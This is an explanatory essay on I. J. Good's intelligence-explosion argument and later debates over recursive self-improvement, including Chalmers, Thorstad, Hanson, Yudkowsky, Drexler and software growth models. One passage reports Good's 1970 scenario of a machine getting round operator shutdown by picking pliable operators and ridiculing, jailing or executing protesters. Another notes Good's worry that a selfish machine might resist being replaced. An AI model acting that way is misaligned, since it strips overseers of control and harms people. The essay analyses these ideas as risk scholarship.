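# I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, and whether to build friendly AI or halt superintelligence

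## What did Good argue, and what did he think should be done?

An intelligence explosion is a rapid growth in machine intelligence caused by machines designing better machines. The British statistician Irving John Good (1916–2009) named the idea in a 1965 paper. He reasoned that a machine better than every human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could produce successors more capable than itself, and people would fall far behind. Good called this an ultraintelligent machine. The usual word now is superintelligence, which Bostrom (2003) applied to machines with general intellectual abilities far beyond those of humans in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

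People who take the argument seriously have mostly responded in one of two ways. Some want to make sure that the first superintelligent machine has aims that are good for humanity and stay good as it grows more capable. This is the project of friendly AI, part of the wider field of alignment, which tries to make the aims and behavior of AI systems match what people intend. Others want an enforced halt to building superintelligence, either for some years or permanently. Good was already asking for machines with the right aims in 1959. Near the end of his life, he came to doubt that competing countries could keep superintelligent machines from taking over.

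### From Bletchley Park to the Perceptron

Good trained as a mathematician at Cambridge and in May 1941 joined Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. There he worked on the German navy's Enigma cipher with Alan Turing, who had set out the basic principles of the computer before the war. Both men were Bayesians, meaning that they started from a probability for each hypothesis and revised it as evidence came in. This method suited Enigma because the machine had too many possible settings to try them all. The documentary maker James Barrat describes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* how the codebreakers used messages they had already broken to work out which settings were very improbable, and so narrowed the search. Good also supplied much of the statistical theory behind Colossus, a room-sized electronic machine with 1,500 vacuum tubes that read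 5,000 characters a second from paper tape. He and Turing played chess together and talked about intelligent machines and an automatic chess player.

Barrat suspects that the war shaped Good's later paper, and that Good thought a much cleverer machine might save the world because a machine had helped to save it once. He admits that the link between Bletchley and the intelligence explosion is not direct. Good himself said in a 1996 interview with his former pupil David Banks that he wrote the paper after looking into artificial neural networks.

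A neural network is a computing system, loosely modelled on the brain, made of many simple units that pass signals to one another. Each connection between two units has a numerical weight that determines how strongly one affects the other. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that the connection between two neurons grows stronger when both are active at once. In 1957 another psychologist, Frank Rosenblatt, used Hebb's work to create the Perceptron, a network on a room-sized IBM computer that learned to recognise simple visual patterns. It adjusted its weights in response to examples, a process now called training, rather than following rules someone had written for the patterns. According to *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, a perceptron can learn any discrimination for which a suitable set of weights exists. It was harder to determine which discriminations have such a set.

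Today's frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) are also neural networks, but far larger than any Rosenblatt could have attempted. The computing power used to train, run and experiment with them is called compute. Researchers often count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is a single piece of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers.

IBM asked Good to evaluate the Perceptron. Barrat dates the request to 1960, but it may well have come earlier, since IBM's research centre issued Good's lecture *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* in June 1959, when he still worked for the Royal Naval Scientific Service. Good judged the Perceptron favourably. He thought neural networks "as likely as programming to lead to an intelligent machine", mainly because so many of their parts work at the same time.

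### The argument of 1965

Good first tried out the paper in talks at the University of California, Los Angeles, in October 1962 and at an electrical engineers' meeting in January 1963. He finished a draft in April 1963 and a slightly amended version in May 1964, according to a footnote reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. The paper came out in the sixth volume of *Advances in Computers* and is cited with two different years. Virginia Tech, where he later taught, lists Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) under the volume's copyright year, while other bibliographies list it as Good (1966).

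Most of the 58 pages in Good's paper are about the brain. Good wanted to explain memory and meaning by a "subassembly theory", which modified Hebb's idea that neurons work in groups, or cell assemblies. He wanted this explanation because he believed that the first ultraintelligent machine would most likely contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and that its builders would need to know how the natural kind works. His guess about circuitry has held up much better than the dates he predicted. Good gave ultraintelligent machines and their value a section of about four pages.

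Good's famous passage opens by defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The machine has to outdo the best human at every intellectual activity, and by a wide margin, so a program that only beats every chess player or every mathematician would not qualify. At this point Good had not yet claimed that anyone could build such a machine.

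He then added a premise that is hard to dispute, that "the design of machines is one of these intellectual activities". It follows from this and the definition that the machine designs machines better than any person does. Good concluded that it "could design even better machines". This goes a little further than the definition, since a designer could be better than every human and still be unable to improve on itself. Good seems to have thought that if people managed to design the ultraintelligent machine, a far better designer should be able to design something better still. That successor would be an even better designer, and the step would repeat. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but the definition leaves some questions open, including whether each improvement is harder to find than the last, and critics have focused on this gap in the argument.

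Good concluded from the explosion that the first ultraintelligent machine "is the last invention that man need ever make", the line that made the paper famous. People could go on inventing, but they would have no practical need to, because the machines would do it better.

Many quotations stop there, but Barrat restores the rest of the sentence, in which Good added the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good expected engineers to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself. But they could rely on its answer only if it were already docile enough to give an honest one. They would therefore need some control over the machine before it advised them, and Good did not explain in that sentence how they would get it. He found it curious that people so seldom raised the point outside science fiction.

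Accounts of the paper also tend to omit its first sentence: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." In 1965, then, Good was advising people to build the machine soon. Barrat connects this with the nuclear arms race, pollution and war, problems so complex that only better thinking could solve them, and Good later described the sentence as his words during the Cold War. He wrote that the machines would create social problems, though they might also solve these along with the older ones, and that people would fear them, respect them and perhaps even love them.

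Good also had an economic argument. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had dismissed building a machine as clever as a person, arguing that people can already make new human brains more easily "by the usual method". Good agreed that a machine of only ordinary ability would be a bad bargain, but answered that Bowden had overlooked the intelligence explosion. Anyone who could build the ordinary machine, he argued, could probably build an ultraintelligent one "at double the cost". If this estimate is right, society will not have a long period to get used to machines of roughly human level, because whoever can afford one can nearly afford its ultraintelligent successor. Good called the estimate "fairly probable", and it is better read as a hunch about hardware than as a finding.

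Good judged it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. The failed forecast does not affect his main argument, which is conditional and does not depend on the date. It does count against his sense of how close the technology was, and against his double-cost estimate, which rested on the same feeling that intelligence was mostly a matter of having enough components.

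### Giving the machine the right aims

Good had been working towards the idea for well over a decade, and *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline by the researcher Luke Muehlhauser (lukeprog, 2012), lists several forerunners. In 1949 the mathematician John von Neumann argued that automata below a certain level of complexity can only produce simpler automata, whereas each one above it can produce others more complex than itself, so the process can become "explosive". Turing wrote in 1951 that machines would soon outstrip people once they had begun to think, and that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Good contributed a specific mechanism, which is that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so machines will take it over along with everything else.

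Good put this argument in print in his 1959 IBM lecture. He said that once a machine is good enough, people can have it design an even better one. An "explosion" follows, machines take over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody needs to work. He thought the result could be utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. People would no longer be deciding by then, so they would have to act beforehand, and he told them how: "The important thing will be to give them the aim of serving human beings." This is the core of the friendly AI proposal, which became a research programme about four decades later. The lecture passage doesn't explain how to give a machine an aim, or how anyone could check that the machine has adopted it.

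Three years later, Good went into more detail in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of a 1962 anthology he edited. He thought that programming alone might not be enough and that builders might need brain-like networks with much parallel working. They would train such a machine much as parents train a baby, by demonstration and by positive and negative reinforcement, and later by talking to it. The hard part would be reaching the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Getting from the lizard to a baby would cost many times more, but getting from there to "the baby Newton and better" would add only a small percentage. This is an early form of the double-cost estimate, and the reasoning is easier to see here. The brains of a genius and an ordinary person are made of much the same material in much the same quantity, so the extra genius should add little to the cost.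 People would then educate the machine, teach it how it was constructed and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. This would lead to an "explosive" development in science, by which Good meant one far faster than any before it.

Good returned to the question of aims, writing that machines that were "properly 'motivated'" could give useful political and economic advice, and that they would have to, to make up for problems they had themselves caused. His examples were overpopulation, once medicine had eliminated disease, and unemployment, once the main machines had designed efficient low-grade robots. He gave two replies to the objection that machines cannot have motives because they feel neither pleasure nor pain. He said that a homing missile already behaves as if it had a motive, and that machines might turn out to feel things after all. The first reply is the useful one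 because it makes the danger depend on what the machine does, so one can worry about its aims without first settling whether it is conscious.

Good noticed that a machine's motives might hinder the explosion, since a selfish machine might not want to design a better one to replace it. He proposed letting the machine improve itself instead, for instance by growing larger. He did not examine the consequences of a selfish machine that keeps growing.

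Good proposed that sooner or later there should be only one of these "futuristic oracles", controlled by the United Nations, because several separate machines might come into conflict. He was optimistic about how this would happen. If America and Russia each built one, the two machines would presumably hold a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and decide to connect themselves into a single machine, which might lead to world government. It is hard to tell how far he was joking ("Oracles of the world unite!"), but he was relying on the machines to end the rivalry between the countries that had built them.

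Good tentatively guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He based his cost estimate on about ten billion neurons in the human cortex, each with perhaps a hundred branches. He thought the estimate might be too high, because electronic parts would one day run about a million times faster than neurons.

The essay is also less certain than the 1965 paper, which used the word "unquestionably". Good allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling. Machines would then be superb at retrieving information and could translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, but most of it would be uninspired by the standards of gifted humans. The hope of explosive progress would rest instead on specially bred men and women. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists, which means only that he considered it more likely than not. In the notes he suggested that a ceiling might arise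 because a brain with too many neurons, real or artificial, could run into insuperable organisational problems, as firms and countries do when they grow too large. He preferred other explanations for why people are not cleverer. An editorial note at the end of the essay adds that some scientific problems may be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would make slow progress on them.

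### Operators, Ludditeniks and an association

By 1970 Good had moved to Virginia Tech and was paying more attention to the dangers. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), he again predicted an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades and proposed that people start an association to deal with the risks. In the passages lukeprog quotes, he argued that even a small chance of the machine arriving soon was enough reason to begin, because the repercussions "would be so enormous, good or bad". He hoped for a thorough discussion of the safeguards by 1980.

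In the same paper, Good described how a machine could defeat the most natural safeguard, which is to have human operators who can switch it off. People would take the machine's advice because the advice was good, so it could recommend who its operators should be. It could choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, recommend that they get good salaries, and later replace them with robots. If protesters objected, it could have them ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and later, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Until that last stage, the machine would need no force, only a position as a trusted adviser, which Good himself had wanted to give it in 1962. He concluded that people must watch the "motivation" of the machines, if possible, "just as we should with politicians". Politicians' motives are also hard to see, so the comparison suggests that this would be difficult.

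Good also considered what would be lost if machines replaced humanity. Their society might continue in a complex and interesting way, but if machines cannot be conscious, no one would be there to experience it. Good assigned such a "zombie world" a utility of zero. He thought that many human societies, in which a few lived in luxury and most in misery, had negative utility, so he preferred a zombie world to them. He was comparing it with the worst of human history rather than with the future humanity might otherwise have had, so his argument does not show that extinction would be a small loss. As late as 1970, he could still write about that possibility quite coolly.

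In "Ethical Machines" (1982), Good turned to a problem that his 1959 advice had passed over. To give a machine good aims, people presumably need to know which aims are good, and Good wrote that after 2,500 years philosophers were nowhere near a solution. He asked whether they had to find one before anybody could design an adequate ethical machine. He would not rule out building the ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it to solve the philosophical problems. His 1965 proviso similarly relied on the machine to explain how to control it, and both ideas have the same weakness. A machine without good aims might give a wrong or self-serving answer about ethics, and the people asking would have difficulty noticing.

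### "Survival" becomes "extinction"

In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography to go with his acceptance speech. He wrote a playful one in the third person, but no one read it out at the ceremony. His assistant and close friend Leslie Pendleton kept a copy. She remembered that he had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion, and after his death she gave the biography to Barrat.

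In it Good returned to the first sentence of the 1965 paper. He wrote that those were his words during the Cold War, and that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction.'" He thought that because of international competition, "we cannot prevent the machines from taking over". He also thought people were lemmings, and he repeated the 1965 paper's remark that man would probably construct the deus ex machina in his own image.

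This is weak evidence that Good reversed his position. It consists of a few lines in an unpublished note, which the public knows through only one writer, and the verb Good used was "suspects". He had already named extermination as a possibility in 1959, so he had changed only how likely he thought it was, as a Bayesian is supposed to do.

In 1962 Good had expected the American and Russian machines to settle their makers' quarrel by satellite, but by 1998 he thought the quarrel would lead to the machines taking over the world. He based this change on the behaviour of states, not on any new discovery about machines. The reasoning was not new. In 1966 a writer named Cade had argued that any nation led by a superior machine intelligence would quickly dominate the world, which was enough to guarantee that some nation would try to build one. Good did not recommend a halt, and on his own premises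 he could have had little hope for one, because the competition that defeats careful control would also defeat an agreement to stop.

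## Does an explosion follow from Good's premises?

Good got from a machine that designs better than people to an "intelligence explosion" in a single sentence. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, broke that sentence into separate premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion can see which premise they have to deny. ("Singularity" is his word for Good's explosion.) Slightly simplified, the premises are:

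1. Before long, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is AI of that level, then soon afterwards there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human. Chalmers calls this AI+.
3. If there is AI+, then soon afterwards there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Chalmers calls this AI++, or superintelligence.

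Chalmers concluded from the premises that there will be superintelligence. He let "before long" mean within centuries and "soon afterwards" mean within decades, so a critic can reject every prediction of a sudden leap and still accept his conclusion.

Each premise also includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or intelligent machines from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers's list includes disasters such as nuclear war, shortages of energy or money, disinclination, and active prevention by legal, financial or military means. An enforced halt would count as active prevention, so someone can accept the whole argument and still campaign to stop superintelligence. Chalmers thought that motives, human or machine, were the most likely obstacle, but he doubted that prevention would work indefinitely. When he discussed this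 with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government would not try prevention, because a foreign power would then be more likely to create such systems first. Good had reached much the same view by 1998.

Chalmers supports the first premise partly by pointing to evolution. Evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. He also argues that the brain is a machine, and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Some philosophers object that such a simulation might understand nothing. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence purely by what a system does, much as Good did with his homing missile.

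### From human-level AI to something better

Chalmers argues that whether builders who reach human-level AI can go beyond it depends on the method they used. He calls a method of creating intelligence extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction already creates human-level intelligence, but it is not obviously extendible, since getting better at reproducing does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation, the simulation of a brain neuron by neuron, has a similar problem, because a more faithful copy of a brain is not a more intelligent one.

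Programming and machine learning look more promising. Programmers can improve almost any program, and people who train a neural network can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. Frontier models come from machine learning, so the second premise is more plausible than it would be if brain emulation were the leading approach.

An opponent could hold that human intelligence happens to be at a limit, either of what is possible or of what people can build. Good considered such a ceiling in 1962. Chalmers replies that it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to hit an upper bound. This seems right, but it is only a reason to think that intelligence above the human level is possible, and it doesn't show how hard that level would be to reach.

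### Why a better designer each time is not enough

The step from AI+ to superintelligence is Good's own argument. Good seems to have assumed that a machine that designs better than its human makers can also improve on itself, and Chalmers makes this assumption explicit.

Even this first step is somewhat doubtful. Good compared his machine with individual people, but large organisations build AI systems. A machine could outdo every individual and still be a worse designer than the thousands of people who made it. The obvious remedy is to run many copies of the machine, which makes it important how much each copy costs to run.

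For the process to continue, the successor has to be a better designer in its turn, and better by enough. Chalmers calls this assumption the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He thinks it is the most promising place for an opponent to attack. Perhaps a 10% increase in intelligence yields only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The difference is easy to see if the first designer starts at 100 on some scale of intelligence:

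| Generation | Every gain is 10% | Each gain is half the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 133.1 | 118.4 |
| 5 | 161.1 | 120.6 |
| 10 | 259.4 | 121.3 |
| 50 | 11,739 | 121.4 |

In both columns, every machine designs a better one. If the gains stay steady, the fiftieth machine is 117 times as intelligent as the first designer, but if they keep halving, no machine ever reaches 122. So "each machine designs a better one" is compatible with an explosion and also with a modest improvement that soon levels off.

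Growth without a ceiling isn't enough for an explosion either. Suppose the gains shrink more slowly, as 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on, with each gain equal to 10% divided by the generation number. Intelligence then eventually passes any level, but it takes about 620 generations to double.

However, Chalmers points out that an explosion requires the thesis to be true only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence, and only for one type of system that people can build. If a hundredfold increase were enough, gains of 10% per generation would reach it in 49 generations.

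The table counts generations, but Good's argument contains nothing about how long each one takes. Ray Solomonoff, another early AI researcher, argued in 1985 that machines designing faster computers would then run faster on them, which would shorten each cycle. If the first cycle takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into four years. The laws of physics rule out infinitely many cycles, but the example shows how much the pace of improvement depends on how fast the machines run. Chalmers treats this "speed explosion" as logically separate from Good's intelligence explosion. He also thinks that a limited gain in intelligence, combined with a large gain in speed, would have some of the same effects.

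Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis is thin. He suggests that a 10% gain in ability would probably bring breakthroughs worth more than 10%, and he offers Turing as an example. He says the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet it made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. A journal symposium on his article drew 26 contributions, and in his reply he was mildly disappointed that none concentrated on this thesis.

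### How much the hypothesis claims

The philosopher David Thorstad did concentrate on it in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He objects that Turing is a single case from the beginning of computing, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries, so the example cannot show that gains stay proportionate through a long series of improvements. The example also conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. And it is odd to call the gap between Turing and an average person small when his designs are evidence that it was large. These objections succeed, and leave the proportionality thesis with little direct support.

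Thorstad's larger objection is that a claim of long, accelerating growth starts out implausible and needs unusually strong evidence. He takes the hypothesis to be that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds the human level by orders of magnitude. He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, but rapid growth often stops. In 1960 von Foerster and colleagues published a model in which continued growth would make the world's population infinite by 2026. The United Nations projection that Thorstad cites shows it leveling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

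He then gives reasons to expect a slowdown. Good ideas become harder to find because researchers make the easy discoveries first. In the United States, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) yielded over forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Bottlenecks also limit progress. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's component processes without limit but not the rest, the whole algorithm runs at most ten times faster. Hardware faces physical and financial limits too, since the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom and new chip factories cost billions of dollars.

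The most important of these points is that ideas get harder to find, and it has a good reply. Thorstad's example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014 research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold, yet the doublings continued because the industry kept putting in more labour and money. The number of human researchers grows slowly, but if AI systems do the research, each improvement can make the next round of research labour cheaper, more plentiful or better. Progress can then speed up even as ideas get harder to find, provided the supply of research grows faster than the difficulty. Thorstad acknowledges that some defenders of the hypothesis already build falling productivity into their models.

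The objection from bottlenecks is harder to answer. Machines may find ways around some of them, but an AI that thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait for someone to build a chip factory. But speeding up research tenfold would be a very large change, even if it fell well short of what Thorstad means by a singularity.

His remaining reason is that performance has grown much more slowly than computing power. In chess and Go, exponential increases in compute have brought only linear increases in Elo rating, the standard measure of a player's strength. He finds similar patterns in protein folding and weather prediction. He notes that if intelligence grew in proportion to the number of transistors on a chip, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, which few people would accept.

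The evidence from games is weaker than it looks, because Elo is a logarithmic scale. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one, and a lead of 800 to a hundred to one, so a steady rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Chalmers's argument also depends on the choice of scale. He admits that if it succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of that measure, so he has to appeal to a measure that fits people's intuitions.

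Thorstad also examines the argument in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where the speed of progress depends on how much design effort people and machines apply and how difficult the problem is. Bostrom supposed that machine capacity had been doubling every eighteen months under roughly constant effort, which would mean that the problem gets easier as machines improve. Thorstad answers that the effort had risen enormously, so the history of chips counts against Bostrom's argument.

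Thorstad shows that nobody has established that a long, accelerating explosion would occur, but he does not claim to show that one is impossible. His statement that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial" is stronger than his arguments support, since they mostly place the burden of proof on its supporters. They also apply less to Chalmers's slower version, in which superintelligence may take decades to follow. If Thorstad is right about the pace, rival projects and the public would have more time to react, and people who fear a catastrophe would have to show that less powerful machines could cause one. Someone would still have to decide what aims those machines should have.

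### Intelligence may not be one quantity

The argument so far treats intelligence as something a machine can have 10% more of. Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher who heard Chalmers present it in a talk, complained in an article on the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies website that Chalmers had refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The published paper defines them, but only by comparing machines with people and people with mice.

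Chalmers replies with a version of the argument that does not rely on the notion of intelligence. It requires only that systems with more of some ability G are proportionately better at creating systems with G, and that people can build a system with more of G than they have. Programming ability is a natural candidate for G, since a better programmer could write a still better programming system. Absent defeaters, G then explodes. Any other ability H also explodes if a large enough increase in G always brings some increase in H.

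This answers the objection but raises the question of which other abilities would improve with intelligence. Chalmers thinks the link is more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy, and he expects calculation to follow intelligence more closely than wisdom does. Also, abilities that go together in humans may not do so in machines. So the explosion might make machines far better than people at programming without much improving their judgement about what to do with the programs. This is a worry for anyone who hopes, as Good did in 1982, to ask the machine for answers about ethics.

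### One project or a whole economy

Good wrote as if one machine would set off the explosion. The economist Robin Hanson disputed this in a long debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of friendly AI, mainly on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008 and again in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, an e-book, collects the posts. Yudkowsky called the event he expected "foom." In a passage quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, he predicted a "fast, local increase in capability" over weeks or hours, after which one AI could quickly produce advances that would take humans decades.

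Yudkowsky argued that throughout history, the processes that produce improvements have hardly changed, even as their products got better. Evolution produced new animals by much the same process of mutation and selection, and people built better tools with much the same brains. Occasionally an innovation such as sex or science changed the process itself and sped up all later improvement. An AI able to rewrite all of its own code would have no fixed part left. He answered the objection that each improvement might require exponentially more effort by arguing that selection pressure on humanity's ancestors had been roughly constant, yet each step had not taken exponentially more time. He admitted that all this was reasoning by analogy.

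Hanson compared the theory with the last three great accelerations in growth, which came with humans, farming and industry. The jumps in growth rate were of similar size. As Hanson understood Yudkowsky's view, it implied that the arrival of humans should have produced a much larger jump than the other two. He thought farming came from slowly accumulated knowledge about plants and animals, with little help from writing, and industry came from networks of specialists, which could form only once the economy was large and dense enough. He added that an AI able to change itself might not have the wisdom to make useful changes.

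Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was measuring the wrong thing. He argued that better design need not show up as growth, since wolves that hunt better but need more food may end up fewer. In his view, farming mattered because it led to a hundred times as many brains and to surpluses that could support specialists. This concedes a good deal to Hanson, who had said that numbers and specialisation drove growth. Hanson asked why anyone should expect a change to the improving process to cause a future acceleration if such changes had not caused the past ones.

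Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes Hanson's later description of the scenario he rejects, in which a small team with resources tiny on a global scale finds one big innovation in AI software. Hanson thought this assumed an unusual "lumpiness" in innovation. *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk* quotes his observation that recent machine learning systems were close to one another in ability and improving gradually. The prediction of a small team has held up poorly, since frontier models have come from companies with enormous computing budgets. But a company that can run many thousands of AI researchers at once has something like Hanson's network of specialists inside its own data centres. His history is therefore stronger evidence against a lone genius machine than against an explosion in one place.

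The right response depends on whether one project pulls far ahead or improvement spreads across an economy. If one project pulls far ahead, its machine's aims could determine the future, and making that machine friendly might be enough. If improvement spreads, there is no single machine to make friendly or laboratory to close.

### Research without a self-improving machine

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019) goes further and describes how AI progress could speed up without Good's machine. AI research consists of many loosely connected tasks, such as devising training algorithms, building tests, finding better network architectures and designing chips. A separate AI system could do each task without being good at everything or modifying itself. As these systems take over more of the work, AI technology improves faster, and so do the systems themselves. Drexler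 calls the end result comprehensive AI services, because the services would include developing new services on request. An individual service could be superintelligent but narrow. For example, a translation system might draw on deep knowledge of history and chemistry but only translate text.

Drexler wrote that the mechanisms of this feedback were already in operation, and he saw no obvious limit to the pace they might reach. He disputed that an explosion needs an agent, meaning a system that pursues its own goals in the world. He thought automated research could produce a self-transforming agent but did not need one. If so, Good's worry about whether the machine is docile concerns an optional product.

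People may still choose the option, though. Drexler warns that advanced services could make dangerous agents easier to build. A customer might well prefer one system that runs a whole project to twenty that each need instructions. In a follow-up to *Reframing Superintelligence* four years later, Drexler judged that his model fitted reality "quite well", although large language models had turned out very different from what he had expected. A single language model can translate, write programs and suggest experiments, which blurs his division of work among specialised systems.

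Hanson and Drexler disagree with Good about where the improvement happens, and Thorstad disagrees with him about how long it can keep accelerating. None of them gives a reason to doubt that AI systems good at AI research would speed it up. This part of Good's claim is secure, and it does not require an ultraintelligent machine. The feedback begins as soon as AI systems can do some of the research better or more cheaply than people, and it grows as better systems do more of it.

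Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow requires gains that hold up over dozens of generations, which no definition of an ultraintelligent machine can guarantee. Whether they do is an empirical question that depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find, how quickly the supply of machine researchers grows, and how much of the work still has to wait for experiments and factories.

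## How fast could machine intelligence grow, and what could slow it?

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, turned Good's claim into a question about returns on investment. An AI uses the results of its intellectual work to develop better algorithms or faster computers, which let it do more intellectual work. Yudkowsky called the gain from this process the return on cognitive reinvestment. Growth sustains itself if this return is high enough, but if it is too low, each round adds less than the one before and the process dies out.

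He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. The reaction's growth depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If k is below 1, the reaction fades. Fermi's team pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod in stages until k reached 1.0006, and the neutron count then doubled every two minutes until they shut the reactor down 28 minutes later. It grew this slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons come out after a delay. With the same k and no delay, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. So the speed of growth depends on both the return and how long each round takes.

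Yudkowsky did not offer the reactor as evidence about AI. Fermi understood uranium well enough to predict which layer of bricks would make the pile go critical, but nobody has a comparable theory of how hard it is to improve an intelligent system. An AI that runs into a shortage might also look for a way around it, whereas the chain reaction could not adapt to the control rod.

He then described what different returns would mean. In the "fizzle", improvement takes exponentially more computing power, so millions of machines as able as von Neumann achieve only slightly more than one would. In the "combustion", k is a little above 1, as he thinks it has been for the world economy, and AI gradually speeds up economic growth. He attributed roughly this view to Hanson. In the "explosion", an AI quickly reinvests its gains by rewriting its software or getting more computers, without waiting for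 anyone to build a chip factory.

In his 2014 book, Bostrom wrote that the rate at which intelligence improves equals optimization power (the design effort) divided by recalcitrance (the difficulty of the problem). This formula is close to a definition, since the only way to find the recalcitrance is to compare the effort with the result, but it does separate effort from difficulty, which are easy to confuse. Once AI does the designing, optimization power rises with the AI's own ability, and improvement speeds up unless recalcitrance rises at least as fast.

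### A growth model for software

Economists have a simple model of technological progress that can be used to estimate both. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied it to AI in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They asked what would happen if AI systems did all the research that improves AI while the stock of computers stayed the same. Progress would then have to come from software, which they define to include algorithms, training methods, data and ways of using a trained model.

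Their toy model starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same computers can then run two researchers. The easy ideas go first, so each doubling takes more papers than the last. If each takes three times as many, two researchers need three months to write the next six papers, and four researchers then need four and a half months to write eighteen. Progress slows down even though the number of researchers keeps doubling. Progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last. At 1.5 times as many, for example, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5 months, then just over 1 month.

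The general model needs two quantities. R is all the research that anyone has done on AI software so far. S is the level of the software, meaning how much intellectual work it gets out of a fixed amount of compute. A power law links them:

S = R^r

Here r is the returns to research, the number of times S doubles when R doubles once. If r is 2, doubling the total research makes the software four times as productive. Once AI does all the research on fixed hardware, the rate at which new research arrives depends on how good the software is:

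dR/dt ∝ S

To double S, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). But after each doubling of S, research also arrives twice as fast. So each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes four months. Ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times as productive, then take the following times:

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Ten doublings |
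|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | twice as long | 341 years |
| 0.7 | 35% longer | about 18 years |
| 1 | equally long | 40 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | about 25 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | about 13 months |

The four-month starting point is only an illustration. Forethought estimated that software efficiency was doubling about every six months, and guessed that this might fall to a month or two once AI did the research. A different starting point would multiply all the times by the same factor, so fairly small changes in r would still produce enormous differences between the rows.

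There is a limit to what a fixed set of computers can do, however good the software. As the software approaches that limit, r must fall towards zero, so the formula with a constant r stops working. With r fixed at 1.2, it gives infinitely many doublings within about 37 months, which is impossible.

Progress can be fast even if r is below 1. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, the software becomes about thirty times as productive within a year. Forethought compared this, very roughly, to how fast the best AI systems were already improving from software, hardware and spending combined. This growth would happen when AI could already do all AI research.

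### Estimating the returns to research

Researchers can estimate r before full automation by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the human research behind it has grown.

The best-known study of research returns is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and three other economists. They compared the rate of progress in various fields with the number of researchers and found that research productivity was falling. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that steady progress in fields from agriculture to semiconductors takes an ever-growing research effort.

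Even so, r was above 1 in Thorstad's example of computer chips. The industry needed about eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971 to keep up the pace, which is just over four doublings. In those 43 years the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, or roughly five times for each doubling of research, so r was about 5. Forethought gives the same figure for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022.

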